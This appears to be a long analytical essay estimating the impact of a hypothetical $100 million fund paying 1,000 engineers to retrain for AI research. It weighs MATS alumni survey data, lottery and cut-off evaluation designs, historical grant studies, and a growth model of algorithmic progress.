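The non-respondents matter even more. If 72 people were 46% of the group, another 85 or so didn't reply. The true success rate could be anywhere from 36%, if all of them had left the field, to 90%, if all of them had stayed. People with good news are probably more willing to answer. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in safety research, the rate would be 57%.

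Other evidence supports a figure in the upper part of that range. Clay also found about 80% of alumni still in AI safety, using public profiles instead of a survey, but he made quick judgements about what counted. His data include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left AI have less reason to mention it. In a follow-up of one extension programme, MATS found 61% working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% doing some safety-related work. A later MATS survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents, but *MATS fellow selection* treats its results as an upper bound because people chose whether to take part.

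#### Why alumni might have moved anyway

People apply to MATS because they already want to do safety research, and MATS selects about one in eighteen of them for their ability to do it. They would do well even without training. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The payment didn't attract these people, though the mentor might still have changed their careers.

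Asking people what influenced them doesn't establish whether a programme changed their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving of 329 people who worked on reducing catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In response to an open question that didn't suggest answers, 60% named a programme that Bergal's team funded among the four main influences on their careers. This is good evidence that the programmes mattered to them. But someone whose career changed because of a university group might have met the same ideas six months later through a friend. The survey also missed most of the people who attended these programmes and then did something else.

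MATS asked alumni more directly about their publications, and 78% said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Those two answers differ a lot, and if most people chose "possibly", the programme's effect could have been small.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster. That is a reasonable aim, but speeding up a career change usually adds less research than causing one, and a count of alumni in the field doesn't show which happened. If the fund brings forward the careers of 300 people by six months, it gains 150 person-years of research. If those people would otherwise have stayed in software and they remain researchers for five years, it gains 1,500.

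The fund's effect also depends on whom the employer would otherwise have hired. Suppose a laboratory has one vacancy and two equally good candidates, and it hires the one the fund trained. Without the fund, it would have hired the other and done just as much research. This matters less where employers struggle to fill jobs or where the fund's candidate is much better than the runner-up, as 80,000 Hours says is often the case.

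### How to measure additionality

The cheapest method is for the fund to look up what rejected applicants are doing 18 months later and compare them with its grantees. Most of the information is public, on professional profiles and in papers' author lists. Rejected applicants are weaker on average, so the comparison exaggerates the programme's effect, but it still gives a useful upper limit. If 80% of grantees reach AI research and 60% of rejected applicants do too, the programme probably raised the rate by no more than 20 percentage points.

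#### Comparing people near the cut-off

The fund can do better by comparing applicants who narrowly missed out with those who narrowly got in. Suppose it scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. Applicants with 69 and 70 are probably equally able, so a large difference in their later careers is likely to come from the grant. The analyst plots the share of applicants at each score who become researchers, fits one line below the cut-off and another above it, and measures the gap between the lines at 70. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers already use it to study grants to scientists.

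This approach works only if small differences in score are mostly noise, and in AI safety they seem to be. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, early in their careers and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. Two of the strongest researchers had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

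Thomas-Walters argues that programmes could do this now with their existing scores, after dealing with consent. MATS's recent process shows why it may be harder. Its clearest numerical cut-off decides which 600 or so applicants go on to individual mentors, and mentors hardly ever chose people from the bottom of that group. Applicants just above the cut-off therefore had almost the same near-zero chance of joining MATS as those just below it, so there would be no jump to measure. Admission was decided later, in dozens of separate rankings. Comparing the 120 people with offers to the 63 on the waiting list would be more informative, provided the analyst knows who later got a place.

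The comparison also doesn't measure the programme's effect on the best applicants. A few excellent people may account for most of a programme's value, and none of them is near the cut-off. But they are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change their careers less than it appears to. A funder deciding whether to add 50 more places needs to know the effect on applicants near the cut-off, which the comparison does measure.

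#### Drawing lots

A lottery gives the clearest answer, because chance alone decides who gets the grant. The fund could run one in its first year:

1. Before applications open, publish the outcome it will measure, such as full-time AI research 18 months after the decision. Ask applicants to agree to a follow-up whether or not they get a grant.
2. Have at least two people score each application independently. Reject applicants who clearly couldn't do the work, and accept a few outstanding ones outright.
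3. Draw lots among the remaining qualified applicants, for example 250 grants among 500 people.
4. After 18 months, have someone who doesn't know who won look up what all 500 are doing. Pay people a small sum to fill in the gaps.
5. Compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, including winners who dropped out and losers who found another programme.

Dropouts need to stay in the comparison because they aren't a random group. If the fund compared only people who finished the programme with people who lost the lottery, it would be removing failures from the funded group alone.

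The fund also has to record which other programmes the losers join, since many will keep applying. In summer 2026, 569 of MATS's roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*. Suppose 95% of the winners take the grant and 20% of the losers join a similar programme, so the share who received training differs by 75 points. If the groups' outcomes differ by 19 points, the effect of the training itself would be about 25 points (19 ÷ 0.75).

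Paying all 250 losers $50 each for their answers would cost $12,500. The 250 grants would cost $25 million.

The main objection to a lottery is that it wastes places on weaker applicants. Kidd made this argument about MATS. He expects very powerful AI within a few years, and he thinks that giving the best mentors slightly worse fellows could do real harm in the meantime. If so, MATS has a good reason not to randomise its strongest applicants. The objection is much weaker for applicants whom the selectors can't reliably tell apart, and it doesn't apply to looking up what past applicants did. The lottery also helps the fund by stopping selectors from favouring the people most like themselves in close cases.

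### How an 80% success rate shrinks

Suppose the fund has paid all 1,000 engineers and surveys them 18 months later. Of the 460 who reply, 80% say they have moved into AI research. The fund then looks up the other 540 and finds that half of them work in AI research. It had also run a lottery for the places, and 45% of the applicants who lost became AI researchers without its money.

| | Calculation | Result |
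|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the survey | 368 of 460 | 80% |
| Success rate among all grantees | (368 + 270) of 1,000 | 64% |
| Success rate without the grant | From the lottery's losers | 45% |
| Effect of the grant | 64% − 45% | 19 percentage points |
| Extra people in AI research | 19% of 1,000 | 190 |
| Extra people, if employers would have filled half the jobs equally well | 190 × 50% | 95 |

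The fund would have spent $125,000 per success counted by the survey, $526,000 per extra researcher, and just over $1 million after allowing for the jobs that others would have filled. Additionality in this example is 190 out of 640, or 30%, the same as the middle estimate for the fund.

Small programmes can't measure an effect of this size well. With 250 winners and 250 losers, the estimate would be 19 points, plus or minus 9, so the fund could be fairly sure that the grants had an effect. With MATS's 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list, the margin would be 15 points, and it would be hard to tell a good programme from a useless one. Several programmes would have to combine their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

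### Whether any programme has done this

Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results, and none had chosen measures of success before starting. Google's and OpenAI's residencies and the two state schemes don't appear to have published a comparison either.

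AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes with the least money at $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. The assessors pointed out that the camp draws on people who are already interested in AI safety and who might have entered the field without it. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

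Funders may know more than they publish. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never shared them. Coefficient Giving reports that applicants to one of its career funding rounds differ widely in how they monitor their results. The Long-Term Future Fund has said that it is evaluating its retraining grants, and ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, plans to add a comparison group. The closest finished study that Thomas-Walters found, by Fodor and Tidmarsh in 2024, was about effective altruism conferences rather than training. It compared attendees with others over time.

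There is a great deal of testimony that paid retraining changes careers, but no controlled result. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research after attending MATS, says Apollo would not exist without the programme. He might well be right, and one such organisation could justify many ordinary grants, but his account doesn't help predict what would happen to the next thousand engineers.

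### Safety-trained people who build more capable models

Some people who train for safety research end up making models more capable, and a safety funder might consider that a worse outcome than if they had stayed in software.

The recorded numbers of alumni working on capabilities are low but inconsistent. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent in 72 (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Counting two people who replied late raises this to 3 in 74 (4.1%). According to MATS, two of these three jobs involved pretraining at Anthropic. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of his 647 alumni, around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. A MATS staff member commenting on Bergal's article gave a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio puts 10% in capabilities, more than double the other estimates. Different definitions of capabilities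 work probably explain part of the gap, since one of the two Anthropic jobs combined pretraining with alignment.

People who think the harm is small point out that safety research is the smaller field, so each newcomer changes it more. Another comment on Bergal's article gives an example in which capabilities has 10,000 researchers, safety has 1,000, and a programme sends 500 people to each. Capabilities researchers then outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The MATS staff member thinks one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 would also be plausible. On either figure, MATS would do far more good than harm. Bergal adds that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that these programmes can hardly speed it up.

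The example works only if the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is running out of time, 500 more capabilities researchers do harm by bringing powerful AI closer, and 500 more safety researchers help only if they can make better use of the shorter time.

A deeper objection is that safety work can speed up capabilities. A model that reliably does what its users want is safer in some ways and much easier to sell. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2023 and 2024, describe a $40,000 grant for work on steering language models. They worried that better steering could make AI more profitable and speed up its development. They thought the grant was probably still right, but said they often find such decisions hard. If the objection is correct, some of MATS's eight safety jobs should be counted on the other side of the ratio.

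Critics also argue that, on a broad reading of history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously. If so, the laboratories' effect on the speed of AI would outweigh that of any number of fellowships. Bergal replies that anyone who blames those efforts for the laboratories should also credit them with the movement that now works on the risks. Both claims rest on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, which no randomised experiment can check. As a more practical test, one participant in the discussion suggests asking whether a programme mainly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful systems.

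The ratio of safety to capabilities jobs can mislead for the same reason as the 80% success rate. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows go into safety and 10 into capabilities, a ratio of 8 to 1. If 70 would have gone into safety and 2 into capabilities without the programme, it added 10 people to safety and 8 to capabilities. If the numbers without it would have been 60 and 10, it added 20 to safety and none to capabilities. A safety funder running a lottery should therefore record how many winners and how many losers go into each field.

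The fund would probably send a larger share of people into capabilities work than MATS does. MATS's fellows applied to a safety programme, and almost a third would have come unpaid. The fund would recruit engineers partly with money, and the frontier laboratories can offer them far more. A safety funder could lose fewer people to capabilities by choosing those with some record of interest in safety, but they are also the most likely to have moved into safety without a grant.

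### How many of the extra researchers stay

On the estimates so far, the grants would move an extra 25, 150 or 380 capable people into AI research. The range from MATS's survey (36%, 57% and 90%) gives a rough idea of what share would still be there a few years later. Rounding those figures to 40%, 60% and 90% leaves about 10, 90 or 340 people.

For a programme that pays 1,000 engineers, reasonable low, middle and high estimates of the lasting addition to the research workforce are 10, 90 and 340 people. The middle figure may be slightly too low, because the estimate of how many grantees are capable already depends partly on who received job offers. It may also be too high, because MATS supervises its fellows much more closely than the fund could afford to. If employers would have filled half of the jobs with equally good people, the 90 would fall to 45, but the reduction is probably smaller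 at the frontier laboratories because they are growing so fast.

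## Predicting research output from grants

In the first three years after training, a newcomer to AI research might produce about 30% as much useful research as the average established researcher. Anything from 10% to 80% is plausible, because nobody has run a trial to measure how paying engineers affects AI research output. The best evidence comes from other sciences, where economists have compared researchers who won funding with similar ones who didn't. Grants made a large difference to people who had no other way to stay in research, but little difference to others.

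### Small grants after the Soviet collapse

In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million over two years, the same sum as the fund's, to scientists in the former Soviet Union, whose salaries had collapsed. The first scheme gave more than 26,000 of them $500 each in cash, about a year's pay. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, concludes that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists who barely qualified, and that they kept people in science.

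Soros wanted to pay quickly, so the scheme had a simple rule that scientists could get the money if they had published three papers in recognised journals between 1988 and 1993 and met a few other conditions. For example, a physicist who published one paper in 1988 and two in 1992 could qualify, but would have got nothing if the first paper had come out in 1987. Ganguli's 2011 working paper, an earlier version of the article, compares 2,602 scientists on either side of this threshold. The fund could compare applicants near its own cut-off in the same way.

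| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of a grant, everyone | Outside Moscow | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | +3.6 | *+1.4* |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | *+8 points* | +38 points | *−54 points* |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points | *−5 points* |

Chance could easily explain the estimates in italics. The others are also less precise than they look. Only 26% of the scientists just above the threshold appear in the data as grantees, because many never applied. So do 11% of those just below it, probably because of errors in matching names. The raw difference in output was therefore small, at 1.97 papers against 1.65 in 1994–1997. To estimate the effect of receiving a grant, Ganguli had to multiply such differences by about seven, which also multiplies any error.

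The estimate that the grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who stayed in science is hard to take literally, because only 10% of scientists just below the threshold, across all regions, emigrated at all. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size. Ganguli also compared the same people's output before and after 1993, and found that qualifying for a grant raised yearly publications by 20%. Since qualifying raised the chance of getting a grant by only 15 percentage points, this implies that a grant raised recipients' publications by about 130%, which fits the claim that grants more than doubled output.

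On these figures, Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. The fund can't expect a price anywhere near that low, because his grants preserved skills that scientists already had. The typical scientist near the threshold had first published around 1976. The fund would first have to help software engineers develop research skills.

The difference between Moscow and elsewhere is more useful to the fund. In Moscow, where there were better-paid jobs outside science and more alternative sources of research money, the grant had no detectable effect on who stayed. An American engineer with a secure salary is in a similar position to the Moscow scientists. A developer in a lower-wage country is more like the scientists outside Moscow, so the Soviet results support recruiting worldwide, even though more of the applicants would mainly want the money.

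Soros also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 top scientists to share among their research teams. Ganguli matched these team leaders with similar scientists who had just missed out, and found that the money raised the leaders' own publications by about 8%. It also seems to have kept junior team members in science for a few years, though Ganguli didn't have their names and had to guess who they were from lists of co-authors. If retrained engineers do similar supporting work, much of their contribution will show up in other people's results, and an evaluation that counts only the grantees' papers would miss it.

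### Applicants who have other sources of money

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied every application for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers score the applications, and the NIH mostly funds those with the best scores until its money runs out. The cut-off score moves with the budget, so the same score can earn a grant in one year but not in another. Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off, Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

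If one more paper is a 7% increase, the losers published about 14 papers in those five years, so they clearly kept working. A biologist whose application fails can apply again, ask a foundation, or join a colleague's grant. Suppose winners receive $1.7 million and losers find $1.2 million elsewhere. The comparison then measures the effect of only the $500,000 difference, so the full $1.7 million appears to have little effect. Jacob and Lefgren think competition among funders explains the small effect.

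That explanation also limits what we can infer from their result about total spending. If a biologist who was denied one grant takes a foundation's last grant instead, another researcher goes without, and the comparison doesn't include that researcher's lost work. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, separates the effect of a grant on one researcher from the effect of more money in the whole field. A funder who adds $100 million to AI research needs to know the effect on the field, and Jacob and Lefgren's $1.7 million per paper is a poor estimate of it.

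Postdoctoral fellowships are a closer match for the fund, because they go to people at the start of a research career. In a companion study, the same two economists found that an NIH fellowship also led to about one extra paper in five years. Junior researchers publish less, however, so this was a 20% increase. A fellowship costs far less than a research grant, so each extra paper was much cheaper.

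Even these junior applicants had alternatives. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (2023) reports that applications for the fellowships fell while the NIH's budget was doubling, most likely because young scientists could take a paid place on a supervisor's grant instead. It finds that fellowships helped keep people in independent research careers. It also warns against relying on the score cut-off to estimate this effect, because NIH staff use their own judgement as well as the scores in choosing whom to fund. If they pick the more promising of two applicants with equal scores, part of the apparent effect of the money is due to their choice.

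Evaluations of the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships, which support American science students for three years, had similar results. *Early Career Achievements of National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Applicants* (Chapman and McCauley, 1993) compared winners with unsuccessful applicants whom reviewers had rated about as highly. The winners were somewhat more likely to finish a doctorate, but they had no consistent advantage afterwards in getting faculty posts or research grants. Most of the unsuccessful applicants were strong enough for a university to pay them as teaching or research assistants, so they had much the same training.

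A fellowship can still change who applies. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005) found in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* that more valuable awards attracted more applicants and led to winners with higher measured ability. Comparing winners with losers can't detect this benefit because both groups applied.

AI research in 2026 looks more like American biology than Soviet physics, in that a strong applicant whom the fund rejects can try Anthropic's fellowship, MATS or a job at an AI lab. The fund will probably affect output most when it supports capable people whom those programs and labs overlook, such as engineers without publications or contacts.

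### Short grants and safe projects

The length of a grant affects what people attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished biologists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI chooses people and lets them change direction, while NIH grants pay for a project described in advance, and renewal depends on short-term results.

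HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI support raised total publications by 39% and papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more papers with fewer citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. One would expect more failures and more great successes if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

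Freedom may explain only part of the difference. According to the science blog Nintil, HHMI scientists receive around $1 million a year and in practice keep the funding for about 15 years. HHMI's selectors may also have recognised promise that doesn't show in a publication record. The study is good evidence that generous, patient funding produces more outstanding work from scientists who have already proved themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from patience alone.

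Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". The fund's grantees would have good reason to fear that it would be, since their income would stop after only six months of research.

Milestones therefore suit the training half of the year, when the exercises have right answers, better than the research half. The fund could start 800 people instead of 1,000 and use the remaining $20 million to give 50 of them four more years at $100,000 a year. On the middle estimate, this would reduce the number of lasting researchers from 90 to 72. It is worthwhile only if the long grants go to people who would otherwise leave research or abandon a more ambitious idea. Many of the best grantees will have offers from laboratories and won't need a long grant. Novices are also riskier to leave alone than HHMI's scientists, because a bad idea and a good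 idea that is taking a long time can look the same for a year or more.

Even a short funding gap after the grant year could cause people to leave. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study by Wei Yang Tham and colleagues of laboratory staff whose NIH grant was renewed at least 30 days late. In laboratories with only one NIH grant, the delay raised the share of staff with no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The fund could decide on extensions in month nine instead of month twelve at no extra cost.

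### What happens when many researchers arrive at once

All these comparisons assume that funding one person doesn't affect anyone else's work, which might not be true with a thousand newcomers. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied a case in which skilled newcomers displaced people already in the field.

After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades and had very different specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Some American mathematicians therefore faced far more competition from the émigrés than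 others did. Hardly anyone had foreseen the Soviet collapse, so the Americans hadn't chosen their fields with this competition in mind.

Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive. They were less likely to write a very highly cited paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of the Americans in competing fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the missing American ones, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

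They attribute this to the limited number of university posts and readers' limited attention. But publication counts may exaggerate the loss. If journals print a fixed number of pages, new authors must displace old ones even when mathematics as a whole is advancing faster. Ideas can also spread without showing up in these counts. Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, American researchers cited the migrants' earlier work more often, though the increase was smaller in mathematics and physics than in chemistry and the life sciences.

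Biomedical science had a milder version of the same problem when the NIH's budget doubled, because the money created candidates for permanent posts faster than it created the posts. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, the average time people had spent in their current postdoctoral job rose by about four months in biomedical fields and fell by about two months in other fields. Papers per person held steady in biomedicine while they declined elsewhere, so the extra money still supported research.

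No study has measured which scarce resource would have this effect in AI. Journal space wouldn't, because researchers post their papers online. Jobs at the frontier laboratories are hard for any one applicant to get, but if research staff grow by half each year, 90 extra people would take fewer than 2% of about 5,000 new posts. In safety research, the same 90 people would enlarge the field by 6% to 12% and could easily take jobs and grants from others.

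Chips for experiments are a stronger candidate, since a laboratory can't expand its supply quickly. Spreading a fixed supply over 10,090 researchers instead of 10,000 would leave each with 0.9% less. A place in a laboratory's main training run may be scarcer still. Each run can include only a limited number of changes, and someone senior has to choose them. Newcomers with plausible but mediocre proposals would take up that person's time even if every proposal failed.

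The fund would probably do the most damage by taking up established researchers' time. Training all 1,000 grantees would use about 25 person-years of that time, and only about 90 grantees would become additional long-term researchers.

### A few people produce most of the results

Research output is more unequal than averages show. Ganguli's data include 386 scientists who just missed the Soros threshold. Half of them published nothing between 1998 and 2002, while one is credited with 63 papers, almost 9% of the group's total. That record may combine several people with the same name, since nobody in the group had published much in the years just before the grants. Excluding it lowers the group's average from 1.86 papers to 1.70 and widens the gap between this group and the scientists just above the threshold by a third.

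Citations, a rough guide to importance, are spread less evenly across scientists than papers are. Among the 18,121 scientists in Ganguli's full sample, the most prolific had published 20 times as many papers as the average, and the most cited had 58 times as many citations. AI research may be even more unequal, given how much of its past progress researchers attribute to the Transformer alone.

This makes it hard to evaluate the programme by its research. If one newcomer in 100 eventually makes an important discovery, the chance that a programme produces at least one is 10% if it adds 10 lasting researchers, 60% if it adds 90, and 97% if it adds 340. Even a well-designed programme that adds 90 would have a 40% chance of producing none, while another programme might look brilliant because of one person. A lottery with 500 applicants can show whether grants change careers, but it is much too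 small to show whether they lead to more discoveries.

In AI, counting papers would also mislead because a grantee who joins a frontier laboratory may never publish again. In Ganguli's data, that grantee would look like someone who had left science. The fund would learn more by asking a few experienced researchers to judge what each grantee had contributed, without telling them who had won the lottery.

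Because research output is unequal, the fund should also expect a typical newcomer to produce less than the average established researcher. If one of ten established researchers produces 55 units of useful research and the other nine produce 5 each, the average is 10, and a newcomer who matches a typical colleague produces half of that. If one newcomer in 40 is exceptional, compared with one in ten established researchers, newcomers average about 6 units, or 60% of the established average.

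### How much a newcomer might produce

The estimates below are judgements. None of the studies measured retrained engineers, and the example of ten researchers is only an illustration. The estimates are averages over the first three years after training, for people who can do the work and stay.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's output compared with a typical established researcher | 20% | 50% | 80% |
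| Adjustment for having fewer exceptional people | × 50% | × 60% | × 100% |
| **Output compared with the average established researcher** | **10%** | **30%** | **80%** |

The middle column assumes that a newcomer reaches 20% of a typical researcher's output in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. Brockman, who had expert help, felt competent but not expert after nine months, so the first year could go better. The low column assumes that newcomers mostly write code that AI agents could have written and never develop research taste. The high column assumes that most projects are short of engineering skill and that newcomers are as likely as anyone else to do exceptional work.

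At these rates, the 10, 90 or 340 researchers who stay would do the work of about 1, 27 or 270 established ones. In the middle case, the newcomers would need almost a year to make up for the 25 person-years their supervisors spent training them.

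## Converting extra researchers into algorithmic progress

Under the middle estimates, the engineers who stay in AI research because of the fund would bring algorithmic progress forward by about 8 hours for each year they work, but the figure could be as low as 11 minutes or as high as six and a half days. The range is wide because the calculation multiplies several uncertain numbers, and because nobody has measured how much faster algorithms improve when a lab gets more people but no more chips.

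### How research effort becomes progress

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation relating research to technological growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI algorithms. A common form is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when the training compute needed for a given level of capability halves.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort.
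- λ (lambda) is how strongly the speed responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling effort raises the speed by only 41%.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort keeps A growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.
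- θ (theta) is a constant that makes the units match.

Research effort combines people (L), experimental compute (E) and AI labour (K), which is the work of AI agents running on the company's chips. A simple way to combine them is:

R = L^a × E^b × K^c

The exponents a, b and c are elasticities. They add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles research effort.

Nobody has measured these exponents directly, but companies' spending offers some evidence about them. If a company would gain more from spending another million dollars on researchers than on chips, it should shift money from chips to researchers until the gains are equal. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company has found the cheapest mix, each input's elasticity equals its share of research spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which puts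 a at roughly one third. Hiring 10% more researchers would then increase effort by 3.2%, since 1.1^(1/3) ≈ 1.032. If λ is 1, progress would also be 3.2% faster, equivalent to about 12 extra days of progress a year.

One third could be too high or too low. A company that can't buy all the chips it wants would gain more from extra chips than it pays for them, so its salary share would overstate the effect of adding people. The salary share would understate the effect at a company that can't find enough good researchers. The 2024 estimate also predates the heavy use of coding agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. No laboratory publishes how its research spending divides between people, experiments and agents.

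Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that provide a rough check. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee while compute grew at its usual rate. For this 900-fold increase in labour, a single exponent of 0.10 would give the lower figure and 0.44 the higher one, so one third is within their range. But the sample is small and drawn from the interviewers' own contacts, and a shortage of chips would limit the gains from a 900-fold increase in labour much more than those from a 10% increase.

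### A faster year and a lasting lead

The figure of 12 days doesn't account for a faster-moving field using up some of its easier ideas sooner, which makes its next steps harder.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The table shows how far ahead 10% more researchers would put the field if λ and β are both 1. In the middle column, the extra group grows in step with the rest of the workforce.

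| Time since the extra researchers started | Lead if they stay | Lead if they leave after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.0 days | 7.0 days |
| 2 years | 9.4 days | 2.3 days |
| 3 years | 10.2 days | 0.8 days |

The lead never exceeds 11 days, even if the extra researchers stay for good. Effort that triples every year grows by 3.2% about every 11 days, so a field with 3.2% more effort has the effort it would otherwise have had 11 days later. If the extra researchers leave, most of the lead disappears within a year, because everyone else is by then working on harder problems.

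How much of the lead lasts depends on β. If ideas didn't get harder to find, the field would keep all of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets a β of 1.01, close to the value in the table. Its average for λ is 1.40, which would make the gains 40% larger. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to believe. Compute grew quickly in the years the estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The calculations here therefore use a λ of 1.

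A lead could also reinforce itself, since better models help researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit. On these figures, a small lead would still fade, though more slowly than in the table.

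### The calculation for the fund

An optimistic funder might assume that 30% of the 1,000 grantees moved because of the money, that half of those stay in research, and that each does half as much as an established researcher. Together they would do the work of 75 established researchers (1,000 × 30% × 50% × 50%). In a small workforce of 5,000, this would add 1.5% to the number of researchers and 0.5% to research effort, or about 2 extra days a year.

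This calculation leaves out grantees who can't learn the work, and it uses favourable figures for newcomers' output and the size of the workforce. The full calculation uses the earlier estimates.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees who can do the work | 250 | 500 | 630 |
| Of these, moved by the money | 10% = 25 | 30% = 150 | 60% = 380 |
| Of these, still in research a few years later | 40% = 10 | 60% = 90 | 90% = 340 |
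| Work they do, in established researchers | 10% = 1 | 30% = 27 | 80% = 270 |
| Existing workforce | 16,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Increase in the workforce | 0.006% | 0.27% | 5.4% |
| Increase in research effort | 0.002% | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| **Progress brought forward in a year** | **11 minutes** | **8 hours** | **6.5 days** |

The true figure is probably much closer to the middle than to either extreme. As ideas get harder to find, the 8 hours would fall to about 5 by the end of the first year. The gain also shrinks as the field grows. If the workforce grows by half each year, the same 27 researchers' worth of work brings progress forward by 8 hours in the first year, 5 in the second and 3.5 in the third, without counting the effect of harder ideas. Even if nobody ever left, the total would stay just under a day.

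The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Progress brought forward in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' output compared with the average researcher | 10% to 80% | 3 to 21 hours |
| Share moved by the money | 10% to 60% | 3 to 16 hours |
| People's share of research effort | 10% to 44% | 2 to 10 hours |
| Existing workforce | 16,000 to 5,000 | 5 to 16 hours |
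| Share who can do the work | 25% to 63% | 4 to 10 hours |
| Share who stay | 40% to 90% | 5 to 12 hours |

The estimated gain depends most on how much newcomers produce, and next on additionality, the share of them who would not have moved without the payment. It depends least on retention, partly because the evidence on retention is better and the range of plausible values is narrower. Changing any one of these assumptions still leaves the gain below a full day.

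Ordinary hiring has a much larger effect than the fund. If the laboratories' research staff grow from 10,000 to 15,000 in a year, research effort rises by 14%, enough to bring progress forward by 53 days a year, about 160 times as much as the fund does. Growth in chips has a still larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3x a year. If experimental compute grew as fast and accounted for the other two-thirds of research effort, its growth alone would more than double research effort in a year.

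### Whether extra people need extra chips

All these figures assume that people can partly make up for a shortage of compute. For example, a careful researcher might need only one well-designed experiment to settle a question that would otherwise take three. If care can't replace experiments, researchers added without extra chips will mostly be waiting for compute.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the company can replace much of one with the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one makes the other less useful. At 0, they are strict complements, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

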